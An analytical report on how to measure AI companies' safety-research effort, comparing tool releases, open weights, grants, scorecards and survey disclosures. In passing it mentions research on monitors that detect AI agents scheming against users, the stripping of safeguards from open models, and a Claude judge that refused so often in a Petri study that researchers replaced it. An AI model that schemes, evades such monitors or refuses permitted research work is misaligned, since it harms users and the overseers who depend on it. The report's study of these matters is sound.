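A simple count adds one for each release, whatever its size. Making Gemma Scope 2 involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters, according to endigest, a site that summarizes technical posts with AI. OpenAI later released a set of written policies on teenage safety for use with gpt-oss-safeguard, which would also count as one release. Petri could count as one tool or three, depending on whether each version counts separately.

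Weighting releases by file size would not measure the effort behind them. Petri's source package is only 145 kilobytes, while Gemma models automatically generated much of the data behind Gemma Scope 2.

Even a release that needs a lot of compute can use only a small share of a large AI company's capacity. The first Gemma Scope took more than 20% of the compute that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3, its 2020 model, according to the online summary *Gemma Scope*. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ calculations. One H100 running at 40% of its top speed would need about 1,800 days to do a fifth of that. A fifth of OpenAI's 2023 compute, or 20,600 H100-equivalents, could do it in about two hours. The researchers' time may well have cost more than the compute.

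A company may also release one tool and use a better one on its own models. Anthropic says Petri has been part of its alignment assessment for every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. But the system card for Claude Mythos Preview lists Petri comparisons separately from the main results of Anthropic's automated audit. A third-party digest of the card, titled *Petri*, describes the public tool as a smaller version in the style of the internal audit. Outsiders can therefore inspect Petri but not the audit that produced the main results.

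gpt-oss-safeguard is an open version of Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal monitoring tool. In OpenAI's tests, the internal tool did better than the open version on a public set of chatbot conversations. The open version did slightly better on another set, but the difference was not statistically significant.

It is even harder to tell whether a company built a tool for safety or to attract customers. OpenAI suggested that a gaming forum could use gpt-oss-safeguard to find posts about cheating, and a review site could use it to find fake reviews. These are ordinary business uses, and developers who adopt the free classifier may later buy other OpenAI products. But OpenAI also worked on the release with ROOST, a nonprofit that develops open tools for online safety, which suggests that it had safety uses in mind too.

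Gemma Scope 2 is easier to count as safety research, because few customers would pay for a dictionary of a model's features. It may still benefit Google by giving researchers a reason to study Gemma instead of a rival's model.

### Open model weights

The Future of Life Institute's list includes no safety papers from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. But all three companies publish model weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy of a model. The institute describes open weights from Z.ai, Mistral and Alibaba as "de facto deep access" for researchers.

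A researcher who has a model's weights can study its internal activity, train it further, or remove its safeguards to see what they were preventing. The researcher can also keep an unchanged copy so that others can repeat the experiment. Companies that offer a model only through their own servers usually allow much less. Gemma Scope 2 would be of little use to outsiders if Google had not also released the weights of Gemma 3.

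DeepSeek also publishes intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Researchers can compare them to find out when a behavior first appeared, which is impossible with only the finished model.

Open models support safety research, as in Slater and colleagues' study of Petri. They first used Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, but it refused so often that they replaced it with three open models, including Z.ai's GLM-5.2. One of their two target models was DeepSeek V4 Flash. Z.ai and DeepSeek therefore contributed to a safety study even though neither has a safety paper on the institute's list.

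Open weights are weak evidence of a company's own safety effort, because a company can release them to win users and developers without doing any additional safety research. Attackers can also remove the safeguards as easily as researchers can, and the largest models need more chips than many academic groups can afford. When checking a pledge to do safety research, it makes more sense to record open weights as support for other people's work than to count them as safety tools.

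A company may also have safety reasons to release fewer weights. According to the institute, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in July 2025 that the company would need to be careful about which models it made open. If Meta kept a dangerous model closed as a safety precaution, outside researchers would lose access to it.

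## Tracking grants and other support for outside researchers

AI companies also support safety research by people they don't employ. This support is easier to verify than work inside a company, because a grant has a recipient who can confirm it. But some of the help companies announce costs them very little.

### What each form of support costs

The Future of Life Institute divides support for outside researchers into mentoring, funding and deep model access. Funding can be cash or API credits, which are prepaid use of a company's models. Deep access gives researchers something ordinary customers don't get, such as an unreleased model, a version without safeguards, or the right to train a model further.

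| Form of support | What the company gives up | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cash grant | The full sum | OpenAI's $7.5 million for alignment research |
| Fellowship | Funding and mentors' time | Anthropic's four-month Fellows Program |
| Mentoring | Staff time | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind researchers who teach at MATS |
| API credits | Computing costs, or lost sales | Usually $1,000 at Anthropic, up to $1,000 at OpenAI |
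| Deep model access | Staff time and some secrecy | Meta's early access for outside evaluators |

Mentoring costs little money but uses the time of people who are hard to replace. If ten researchers each spent four hours a week with trainees for 12 weeks, the total would be 480 hours, or about a quarter of one person's working year.

The list price of API credits usually overstates their cost. Suppose a researcher receives $1,000 in credits and uses three quarters of them, and the company spends 40 cents on computing for every dollar it charges. The credits cost the company $300:

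$1,000 × 0.75 × 0.40 = $300

The cost is higher if the researcher would otherwise have paid for the usage, because the company loses $750 in sales. It is also higher if the company is short of chips and has to turn away a customer. Even so, these programs are small. If all 604 technical safety researchers in McAleese's worldwide estimate received $1,000 each, the total list price would be about $600,000, and the cost under the first set of assumptions would be about $180,000.

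Some developers offer more. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) announces grants of up to $50,000 for safety research on open-weight models. The grants are credits for the company's own service, Tinker, so the same discount applies.

In September 2026, OpenAI committed $1 billion in AI tools, training and technical aid to help operators of essential services defend themselves against cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). The cost to OpenAI depends heavily on how it prices its own products, and little of the support is likely to go toward research.

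### The record of grants

OpenAI's best-documented grant is its February 2026 commitment of $7.5 million, or about £5.6 million, to the Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). OpenAI announced the grant in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* and has no say in which projects receive the money. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* also lists £5.6 million from OpenAI, in a total of £27 million, which confirms the commitment but not that OpenAI has paid.

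UK AISI chose the 60 projects from more than 800 applications. If the projects shared the whole £27 million, the average grant would be £450,000, and OpenAI's contribution would pay for about 12 grants.

UK AISI also names Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services as backers but gives no amounts for them. Anthropic had supported the fund since its launch in July 2025, seven months before OpenAI joined. A list of announced sums would therefore show $7.5 million for OpenAI and nothing for Anthropic, even if Anthropic had given more.

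In December 2023, while its Superalignment team still existed, OpenAI announced a partnership with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, to give outside researchers $10 million in grants.

Joint funds make it hard to tell what each company contributed. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, set up a fund in October 2023, three months after the White House commitments. According to the forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the four companies and several philanthropic donors provided more than $10 million. The forum does not say how much each gave. If the total was close to $10 million, the companies gave an average of less than $2.5 million each, because the philanthropic donors provided part of it.

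The forum has reported money received as well as money promised. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from December 2025, names 11 organizations that "have received more than $5 million" after answering requests for proposals from late 2024. The nonprofit that ran the fund announced its closure in June 2025, which may explain some of the delay. Anyone who counted the full $10 million as effort in 2023 would have counted about half of it at least two years early.

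The largest annual program on record, the Google DeepMind AI Safety Research Fund, may not exist. The Future of Life Institute lists the fund as distributing $5 million to $15 million a year, but it cites a third-party grant directory, and no announcement of the fund by Google has been found. Another directory, Granted AI, removed its entry for the fund after failing to confirm it against an official source. The Future of Life Institute's listing is not evidence of effort until Google confirms the fund.

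Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) confirms a different program and invites proposals for up to $10 million in grants to study what happens when large numbers of AI agents from different organizations interact. The company is running the program with three other funders and support from Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, but does not say how they will divide the cost. One partner's announcement, Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, also confirms the program but omits "up to", which makes the maximum look like a fixed sum. Google DeepMind announced the program on June 11, 2026, eight days after the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its index, so the index omits this program but includes the unconfirmed fund.

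The Future of Life Institute found no grant program for outside safety research and no formal mentoring program at Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral. Four of the six (xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral) did not answer the institute's survey, so it relied on public material for them and could have missed a grant that nobody advertised. Several of the six help outsiders in other ways by publishing open weights, and Meta gave evaluators several versions of its Muse Spark model before release.

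### One grant beside a research budget

OpenAI's $7.5 million is tiny compared with what the company spends on research. Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI's compute spending in 2026 is about $50 billion. If half of that goes to research, as in 2025, the comparison is:

0.5 × $50 billion = $25 billion

$7.5 million ÷ $25 billion = 0.03%

At that rate, OpenAI spends $7.5 million on research compute in less than three hours. The estimate leaves out salaries, and including them would make the grant's share of research spending even lower. The split between research and other compute could have changed, but even if only a tenth of the compute money went to research, the grant would be 0.15% of that amount.

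Comparing the grant with OpenAI's spending on internal safety research would be more useful, but the company has not published that figure. If safety received 6% of OpenAI's research compute, the share Anthropic estimated for one week in July, OpenAI would spend $1.5 billion on it in 2026, and the grant would add 0.5% to that. Leaving grants out of an estimate of OpenAI's total safety spending would hardly change the result.

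DIGIT, a technology news site, called the entire £27 million fund "a rounding error" compared with spending on AI development. The $7.5 million grant looks much bigger when measured in researchers' time. If an outside researcher costs $150,000 a year, it pays for 50 years of work. The 15 technical safety researchers in McAleese's count for OpenAI would need more than three years to do that much work. Many of the Alignment Project's grantees work on theory, which needs far less compute than training a large model, so the same money funds more research there than it would inside OpenAI.

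### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has promised far more than the company. The foundation describes an initial commitment of $25 billion to two programs, one on life sciences and curing diseases and the other on "AI resilience", but gives no deadline for spending the money.

In March 2026, OpenAI wrote that the foundation "expects to invest at least $1 billion" over the next year in those two areas, jobs and community programs. Some of this counts toward the $25 billion. *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* (Beaty, 2026) described the announcement as a pledge to grant $1 billion. OpenAI's own wording is weaker, because it states only an expectation, and "invest" can cover spending other than grants.

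Whether this spending counts as OpenAI's effort is debatable. The foundation's money comes from its stake in the company, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* points out that much of this wealth is on paper, not in cash. If the foundation sells shares to pay for a grant, OpenAI's managers give up no chips or researchers. The grant is therefore weak evidence of the company's priorities, which are the subject of the White House and Seoul commitments.

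The case for counting the foundation's grants toward the Charter is stronger. OpenAI published the Charter before it moved its operations into a for-profit subsidiary. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation in October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The organization that made the promise is therefore arguably the one now making the grants.

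In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba wrote that the foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in AI resilience grants in four areas: preventing engineered pandemics, protecting critical computer systems, AI's effects on young people, and the safety of AI models themselves. Only the last is clearly AI safety research in the Charter's sense, though the White House commitments also mention protecting children. Zaremba does not say how much each area will get. An equal split would give model safety about $32 million, more than four times OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project.

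The foundation's other large grants have different purposes. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets, and *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) lists 163 local nonprofits that will share $50 million.

| OpenAI Foundation program in 2026 | Announced amount | Includes AI safety research |
|---|---|---|
| First life sciences grants | $100 million | No |
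| Public Data for Health | More than $125 million | No |
| People-First AI Fund | $50 million | No |
| AI resilience | More than $130 million | In part |

These four sums total about $405 million. AI resilience is about a third of that, and model safety would be about 8% if the resilience money were split equally.

Tax filings make it possible to check some of the foundation's announcements, because American nonprofits have to publish annual returns. The foundation's return for 2025 shows about $41 million in grants to more than 200 organizations, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) had already reported where nearly all of it was going. The recipients were 208 community groups working on things like job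 training, veterans' mental health and AI literacy. The difference between the two figures is the most that could have gone to anything else:

$41 million − $40.5 million = $0.5 million

Because the $41 million is rounded, the remainder could be from zero to about $1 million. If the return includes all the community grants, the foundation gave almost nothing to safety research in 2025, although its stake in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion at the end of the year.

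The OpenAI Foundation's giving grew quickly in 2026. *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported in December that the foundation had approved $1 billion in commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. The foundation has already reached the amount it said it expected to invest by March 2027 if approved grants count as investment, but it is still short of it if only payments count.

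The return for 2026 could help settle the matter, but it may not appear until late 2027. It also may not show exactly how much cash the foundation paid, because nonprofits that use accrual accounting can record a grant when they promise it.

OpenAI's for-profit company has no public tax return like the ones nonprofits file. According to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*, the nonprofit reported $51 million in expenses in 2018 and only $3.3 million in 2019, after OpenAI moved its operations into the for-profit subsidiary. Before the move, anyone could look up roughly what OpenAI spent in a year. Now, outsiders who want to check a grant from the company have to rely mostly on what recipients say.

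At $1 billion a year, the foundation would take 25 years to meet its larger commitment. *$1 billion is not enough*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a charity that expects superintelligent AI soon should plan to spend everything quickly. It also criticizes the commitment for not mentioning any plan to sell shares.

A shortage of good proposals may be one reason to go more slowly. UK AISI shortlisted only 101 of at least 800 applications. Funding the 41 shortlisted proposals it did not select would have cost about £18 million, at £450,000 each. A funder with billions to spend on safety research would soon have to accept weaker proposals or help build new research groups, which takes time.

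### Whether grants replace internal work

A company that funds outside researchers may be adding to its own safety research or replacing some of it. OpenAI argues that the two kinds of work differ, because its own researchers concentrate on problems that require its most advanced models and a lot of compute, while independent researchers are often at least as well placed to explore new theories. Mia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, said the grant "complements our internal alignment work", DIGIT reported.

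The projects give this argument some support. One UK AISI grant went to economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere who are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. OpenAI would probably not have hired them to do this, so the grant is unlikely to have replaced work inside the company.

Some of the Frontier Model Forum's grants fund work closer to what developers already do. Faculty AI received money to automate tests for biological misuse, and Apollo Research received money to build monitors that detect AI agents scheming against their users. Companies that sell advanced models need such tests and monitors anyway, so the grants could save them some work. But outside researchers may find problems that a company's own staff would miss or prefer not to publish.

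A rise in grants can hide a fall in total effort. Suppose a company that has never funded outside research closes a safety team of ten people, who each cost $1 million a year including compute, and gives $3 million to universities. Its spending on safety research falls from $10 million to $3 million, but an observer who tracked only grants would report an improvement. Checking the company's safety headcount over the same period could reveal the cut.

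Fellowships are harder to separate from internal work, because fellows work with the company's own researchers and some may later join its staff. Their work can also be counted twice. For example, fellows helped develop Petri, a tool Anthropic released, so anyone who added up the company's fellowships and released tools would count some effort twice.

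## Scorecards that combine several proxies

Some observers combine several kinds of evidence about a company into one score or grade, so that one proxy's strengths might make up for another's weaknesses. Two such scorecards cover safety research. OpenAI scored 83% on one, but on the other it got a D+ in the category that includes safety research.

### Yes-or-no scores for the White House commitments

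Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 indicators and scored 16 companies yes or no on each. A yes means they found enough public documentation from the company to show that it had done what the indicator describes. A no can mean that the company did nothing, or that it did the work but published too little about it. They considered evidence up to December 31, 2024, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analyses, so each company's score depended on what it chose to publish.

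OpenAI scored highest, with 25 yeses out of 30 (83.3%). Anthropic scored 80.0% and Google 76.7%. The average was 53.3% according to the published version's results section, though the abstract gives 54%.

Four of the 30 indicators cover the commitment to prioritize research on societal risks. The table shows how the six companies with the highest overall scores did on those four.

| Company | Empowers trust and safety teams | Advances AI safety research | Advances privacy | Protects children | Yeses |
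|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| OpenAI | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Microsoft | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Meta | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Amazon | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Anthropic | No | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |

To get a yes for AI safety research, a company had to produce research, or develop research tools, for building safeguards and testing safety. All six companies did, and so did at least four of the other ten.

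The evidence behind these yeses varies a great deal. Wang and colleagues gave Google a yes because it regularly publishes and funds AI safety research, and Nvidia a yes for a free toolkit that helps developers build safer chatbots. They cited a 2023 statement of research directions for Anthropic and the Preparedness Framework for OpenAI, which is a policy for managing severe risks, not a piece of research. Both companies' papers are better evidence. By the end of 2024, the Future of Life Institute's list of extreme-risk research included 14 papers from OpenAI and 18 from Anthropic, so their yeses are probably right. But if a policy document is enough, a company could get a yes without doing much research.

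What the indicator should count as safety research is also debatable. Wang and colleagues gave Adobe a no because they did not count its work on AI fairness as safety research, although the White House commitment names bias and discrimination as subjects to study. They gave Apple a yes, citing a paper about reducing toxic language in models' output.

A yes therefore shows that a company had done, or at least described, some safety research by the end of 2024. It doesn't show how much the company did, or whether it did more after signing the commitments. For example, OpenAI created and disbanded its Superalignment team within the study period, and neither event would have changed its yes. The rule against press reports also excluded Fortune's account of the team's shortage of compute.

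The overall score is an even weaker measure of research, because safety research is only one of 30 indicators. If OpenAI had done none, its score would have dropped from 83.3% to 80%. Its membership in the Frontier Model Forum added twice as much, because it earned the company two yeses for sharing information. Anthropic got four of its 24 yeses by default, for labeling AI-generated audio and images, which its models don't produce.

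Two of the researchers scored every company independently and agreed on 75.6% of the decisions, and the whole group then settled the rest. If each had said yes at random 53% of the time, they would have agreed on about half, so their agreement was roughly midway between chance and perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues attributed much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments, and called the four research indicators "exceptionally broad and difficult to judge".

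They responded by setting a minimum standard. A company that took a constructive step got a yes even if its other actions undermined that step. Meta, for instance, got a yes for protecting children because it works with child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

### Expert grades in the AI Safety Index

For the Summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, which it grouped into six domains. Seven experts in AI and its governance then graded the companies from A to F, with each expert grading the domains that matched their expertise. They used absolute standards, so every company could have gotten an A. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades to get each company's overall grade.

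Safety research belongs to the Existential Safety domain, whose four indicators cover a company's strategy for preventing extreme risks, its monitoring and control of the AI systems it uses internally, its technical safety research, and its support for outside researchers. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+ in this domain, Google DeepMind got a D, and the other six companies got an F. No other domain had such low grades across the industry.

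The reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" at any of the three leading companies. The institute explains that these companies scored above the rest only because they had done more research and given outsiders more support. On this account, research can raise a company's grade from an F to a D, but a good grade also requires a credible plan. One reviewer also objected to interpretability as the main technical strategy because "detection is not prevention", an objection that a larger interpretability team might not answer.

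The institute set no fixed weights for the indicators, so the experts could reach different grades from the same facts. Suppose they all agree that a company deserves a B, worth 3.0 points, for its research and outside support, and an F, worth nothing, for its strategy and monitoring. The grade then depends on how much weight each expert gives to research and support:

80% weight: 0.8 × 3.0 = 2.4, or C+

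50% weight: 0.5 × 3.0 = 1.5, or D+

20% weight: 0.2 × 3.0 = 0.6, or F

The experts graded whole domains, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Readers therefore can't tell how much of OpenAI's D+ reflects its research.

The institute acknowledges that companies control most of the evidence, so it is hard to tell a company with poor practices from one that has good practices but publishes little about them. It says it can't verify what companies report and has to assume it is true. It also concedes that the index may undervalue safety culture and that the experts' backgrounds shape their judgments. Errors in the evidence can affect the grades too. For instance, the material on outside support included the Google DeepMind research fund that no announcement by Google confirms.

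The institute also campaigns on AI risk, and its index reflects some of its policy positions. One indicator, in another domain, records whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. In the index, the institute also urges Anthropic and Google DeepMind to restore earlier promises to pause development if risks became too high. A company could do excellent safety research and still disagree with both positions.

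The experts graded independently, but the institute chose them, the indicators and the evidence. Some of the experts are campaigners themselves. Sneha Revanur runs Encode, a youth-led group that advocates AI regulation, and David Krueger initiated a prominent public statement on AI risk. A panel that worried less about extreme risks might have given higher grades for Existential Safety. Such a panel would be less likely to change the companies' ranking, because a strict grader tends to lower every company's grade.

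### Existence and adequacy

OpenAI's 83% and its D+ are compatible because they measure different things. Wang and colleagues checked whether a company had done anything that fit its promises. The index's experts judged whether the company was prepared to manage extreme risks from AI systems that could match or exceed human abilities. A company could pass the first test with a single safety researcher who had published one paper. It could fail the second even with a thousand safety researchers if nobody knew how to control such systems.

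Most changes in effort would leave both results the same. If a company doubled its safety staff from 50 to 100, it would still get a yes and could easily still get a D. The grade could even fall to an F if the company's models became dangerous faster than its research advanced. OpenAI's 83% and D+ are therefore both weak evidence about whether it prioritizes safety research.

Checking for any activity at all is a reasonable, if lenient, test of the White House commitment, which names no amount. OpenAI's Charter promises as much research as safety requires, so the adequacy of the research matters much more there, and the D+ is more relevant than the 83%.

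The index's overall grades are less useful for checking research pledges because they also cover whistleblowing policies, military use and models' scores on safety tests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index based entirely on such test scores, which are outcome measures. It measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. A company could do well on it with effective product safeguards and very little research.

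### How three companies rank on each proxy

If all the proxies measured the same effort, they should put the companies in roughly the same order. The table ranks Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind on the available figures. It omits released tools because nobody has published a complete count for the three.

| Proxy | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety staff, narrow count (McAleese, 2025) | 1st (40) | 3rd (15) | 2nd (30) |
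| Safety staff, broad count (Olson, 2026) | Not ranked | 1st (about 200) | Not ranked |
| Safety and alignment job openings, May 2026 | 1st (18) | No figure | 2nd (6) |
| Share of all openings in safety and alignment | 2nd (4%) | No figure | 1st (9%) |
| Safety's share of research compute | 6% for one week | No figure | No figure |
| Extreme-risk papers, 2023 to May 2026 | 1st (46) | 3rd (28) | 2nd (40) |
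| Extreme-risk papers, 2025 only | 1st (20) | Joint 2nd (9) | Joint 2nd (9) |
| Trend in safety's share of publications (Finke) | 3rd (falling) | 1st (rising) | 2nd (rising slightly) |
| Cash for outside safety research, 2026 | Amount undisclosed | $7.5 million | Part of a joint program of up to $10 million |
| White House research commitment | 3rd (2 of 4) | 2nd (3 of 4) | 1st (4 of 4, for all of Google) |
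| Existential Safety grade | Joint 1st (D+) | Joint 1st (D+) | 3rd (D) |

Anthropic comes first on the narrow staff count and on papers, and shares first place on the Existential Safety grade. These results are not fully independent, because McAleese relied partly on research output to estimate the size of each team, and the index's experts saw the same list of papers that produced the paper counts. Anthropic's papers could therefore have helped it on all three.

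The largest disagreement is over safety staff at OpenAI, which ranks last on the narrow count and first on the broad one. By Olson's figures, OpenAI has more safety staff than the other two companies combined. Most of the disagreement probably comes from how each count defines safety staff.

Definitions also explain the White House result, where Google leads Anthropic only because of its trust and safety team and its privacy research. All three companies got a yes on the indicator for AI safety research. For job openings, the order of Anthropic and Google DeepMind depends on whether the observer measures the number of safety openings or their share of all openings.

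The same distinction could explain why Anthropic ranks last on Finke's trend but first on papers. Anthropic's result on the trend may also be lower because Finke's data leaves out the alignment blog.

Google DeepMind's lead over OpenAI in papers depends largely on the starting date. It leads by 12 papers since 2023, but 11 of those come from 2023, when it published 13 and OpenAI published 2. From January 2024 to May 2026, Google DeepMind published 27 and OpenAI 26, a difference that chance could easily explain. Anthropic published 39 in the same period, so its lead doesn't depend on including 2023.

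The index puts OpenAI ahead of Google DeepMind on Existential Safety, even though the two companies' recent paper counts are almost equal. The experts may have preferred OpenAI's strategy, internal monitoring or support for outsiders, or the difference may come from how they weighed the four indicators. Readers can't tell which of these explains the gap without the experts' individual grades.

### Why averaging does not remove a shared bias

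An observer might try to settle these disagreements by averaging the proxies. This works if their errors are independent, because some will be too high and others too low, and the errors will partly cancel out. It fails if all the proxies are wrong in the same direction:

average of the proxies = true effort + shared bias + average of the individual errors

Suppose a company's true effort is 50 on some scale, and three proxies each overstate it by 10 because the company publishes unusually freely. The proxies also have individual errors of +6, −4 and −2, so they read 66, 56 and 58. The individual errors cancel out, but the average is still 60. Adding a hundred more proxies of the same kind would not bring it closer to 50. An observer might even become more confident in the wrong figure, because so many proxies give similar readings.

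Most of the proxies in the table are biased toward companies that reveal more about their work. If Google DeepMind holds back a safety paper after internal review, the paper count falls by one, the index's experts have less research to credit, and anyone estimating the team's size from its output may lower their estimate. Averaging the proxies would then penalize the company three times for one unpublished paper, even though its researchers did the same amount of work.

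Evidence from people outside a company's control can expose this bias. The Future of Life Institute used investigative journalism as well as company documents, so its index depends somewhat less on what companies choose to reveal than the White House scores do. But leaks are biased too. Contented employees have less reason to contact a reporter, so leaks may make safety effort look smaller than it is, while company statements probably make it look larger. Nobody knows the size of either error, so treating the two kinds of evidence as the ends of a range is safer than averaging them.

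## What companies disclose about safety resources when asked or required

Companies could remove most of the uncertainty in these proxies by stating how many people and how much money and compute they give to safety research. Outsiders have asked them directly, and governments have set up reporting schemes that touch on the subject, but the answers contain few figures. The only staff numbers come from xAI and Z.ai, neither of which has a paper on the Future of Life Institute's list of extreme-risk research.

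### A direct question about staff

The institute has asked companies about their safety staff three times, in the survey for its AI Safety Index. It asks them to describe the work of each team "focused primarily on technical AI safety research" and give the team's approximate number of full-time-equivalent technical staff. Companies are supposed to count each person once, on their main team, and to distinguish immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks, from longer-term research. A full answer from OpenAI would explain much of the gap between McAleese's figure of 15 safety researchers and Kolter's figure of 200 safety staff.

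| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Described its teams, no numbers | Named teams, no numbers | Named teams, no numbers |
| Anthropic | Did not return the survey | Named teams, no numbers | Named teams, no numbers |
| Google DeepMind | Did not return the survey | Left the question blank | Left the question blank |
| Meta | Did not return the survey | Did not return the survey | Named teams, no numbers |
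| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | Called the matter confidential | 20 to 30 | "10+" |
| xAI | 4, on two teams | Left the question blank | Did not return the survey |

DeepSeek has never returned the survey, according to the Future of Life Institute's record for 2025 and its two later reports. Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, which joined the index later, haven't returned it either.

The three editions covered seven, eight and nine companies, so companies had 24 opportunities to answer. They returned the survey 13 times and gave a staff count three times. When the institute grades information sharing, it considers whether a company engaged with the survey, but a company can return the survey and still skip a question.

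A company that leaves the staffing question blank may still employ safety researchers. Google DeepMind left it blank twice but clearly employs some, because it has published 40 extreme-risk papers since 2023. xAI's blank is harder to interpret because its earlier answer was low. In responses the Future of Life Institute (2025) published that summer, xAI reported three FTEs on a team that did both longer-term research and product safeguards, and one on a product safety team. At most three FTEs therefore went to longer-term research, and nobody outside xAI can tell how that team divided its time. xAI hasn't answered the question again, so its own figures can't show whether the team grew.

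OpenAI's answers became longer but no more informative about effort. In summer 2025, it wrote only that it had several teams working on safety, alignment, evaluations and related subjects. That winter it listed seven subteams and projects, including interpretability and work against scheming, and in 2026 it added an eighth, preparedness. OpenAI had set up its preparedness team in 2023, so the addition isn't evidence of growth. An entry on the list could be a two-person project or a team of fifty. The list was soon out of date because OpenAI dissolved the preparedness team in August 2026, a month after the institute published the answers.

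OpenAI did give figures for other kinds of support. In its 2026 response, in the Future of Life Institute's report, OpenAI mentioned $2 million in grants for outside research on AI and mental health, for which more than 1,000 people or groups applied. When asked whether it has a plan to keep AGI controllable, the company also cited the OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion commitment. The survey does not include the number of people who study alignment inside the company.

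### Z.ai's two figures

Z.ai is the only company that has given a staffing figure twice. It reported 20 to 30 technical FTEs in winter 2025 and "10+" in summer 2026. The two answers cover different teams, so the apparent drop of half or more may not reflect a cut.

The first figure, which the Future of Life Institute published in December 2025, combined an evaluation team, a safety team and a post-training team. In post-training, developers take a model already trained on a large body of text and teach it to follow instructions, solve problems and refuse harmful requests. This work largely serves both safety and usefulness, so some of the 20 to 30 people may have spent most of their time making the model more useful. Z.ai declined to say what the teams did. The second figure covered only a Safety Center, which handles immediate product safety such as jailbreak prevention and classifiers.

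Suppose that in late 2025 Z.ai had 5 people on evaluation, 8 on safety and 12 on post-training. It would have reported about 25. If the Safety Center then had 12 people in 2026, the reported number would have fallen by about half, even though the dedicated safety team had grown from 8 to 12. Z.ai might also have moved evaluators to a team that it left out of its second answer.

"10+" also has no upper limit. It could mean 11 people or 30, so the two answers would be compatible even if they covered the same teams. Neither answer shows how many people do longer-term research.

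Z.ai still disclosed more than its larger rivals. In summer 2025 it refused to answer, citing confidentiality, but six months later it gave a range. A company that calls information confidential in one survey may therefore still be able to release it later.

### Reports on the G7 code

The G7 governments promised monitoring for their 2023 code of conduct, and this took the form of a reporting scheme run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries. The scheme opened in February 2025, and its first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

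One section of the original questionnaire covers research and investment, the subject of Action 8 of the code. Its main question is how an organization advances research and investment in safety, fairness, interpretability and related areas. A company can answer this in full without disclosing how much research or investment it undertakes.

OpenAI wrote in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) that it invests "heavily" in internal research on the safe deployment of its most advanced models. It described work on robustness, interpretability, bias and misuse, and said it gave grants to outsiders, but it included no figures for any of this. When the form asked about projects and investments that support AI safety and tools for reducing risk, OpenAI referred readers to an earlier answer about labeling AI-generated content. The only sum in that answer is a $2 million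 fund, created with Microsoft, to support AI education and understanding.

Google answered the same main question in its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission by reporting that it had published more than 300 papers on "responsible AI topics". It didn't say over what period, and the subjects it listed range from cybersecurity to health equity. The total doesn't show how many safety researchers Google employed. Google also cited its support for the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund without saying how much it had contributed.

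Anthropic gave the least information in the report itself. All four answers in the research section of its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) direct readers to parts of the company's Transparency Hub, a website about its voluntary commitments. This avoids repetition but makes the report a weaker record, because Anthropic can edit the website at any time. A reader who follows the reference in 2027 may not find what the company was saying in April 2025.

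Companies can give staff numbers under the reporting scheme if they choose to. In its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission, Microsoft reports more than 10,000 security researchers, analysts and threat hunters in its threat intelligence community. These people track hackers and other attackers, which is not the kind of safety research that AI developers have pledged.

The OECD says it does not review or verify submissions before publishing them, so it would not check safety spending even if companies reported it. It also tells organizations to leave out confidential and proprietary information. A company that considers its safety staffing confidential, as Zhipu did in 2025, would be following the instructions by omitting it.

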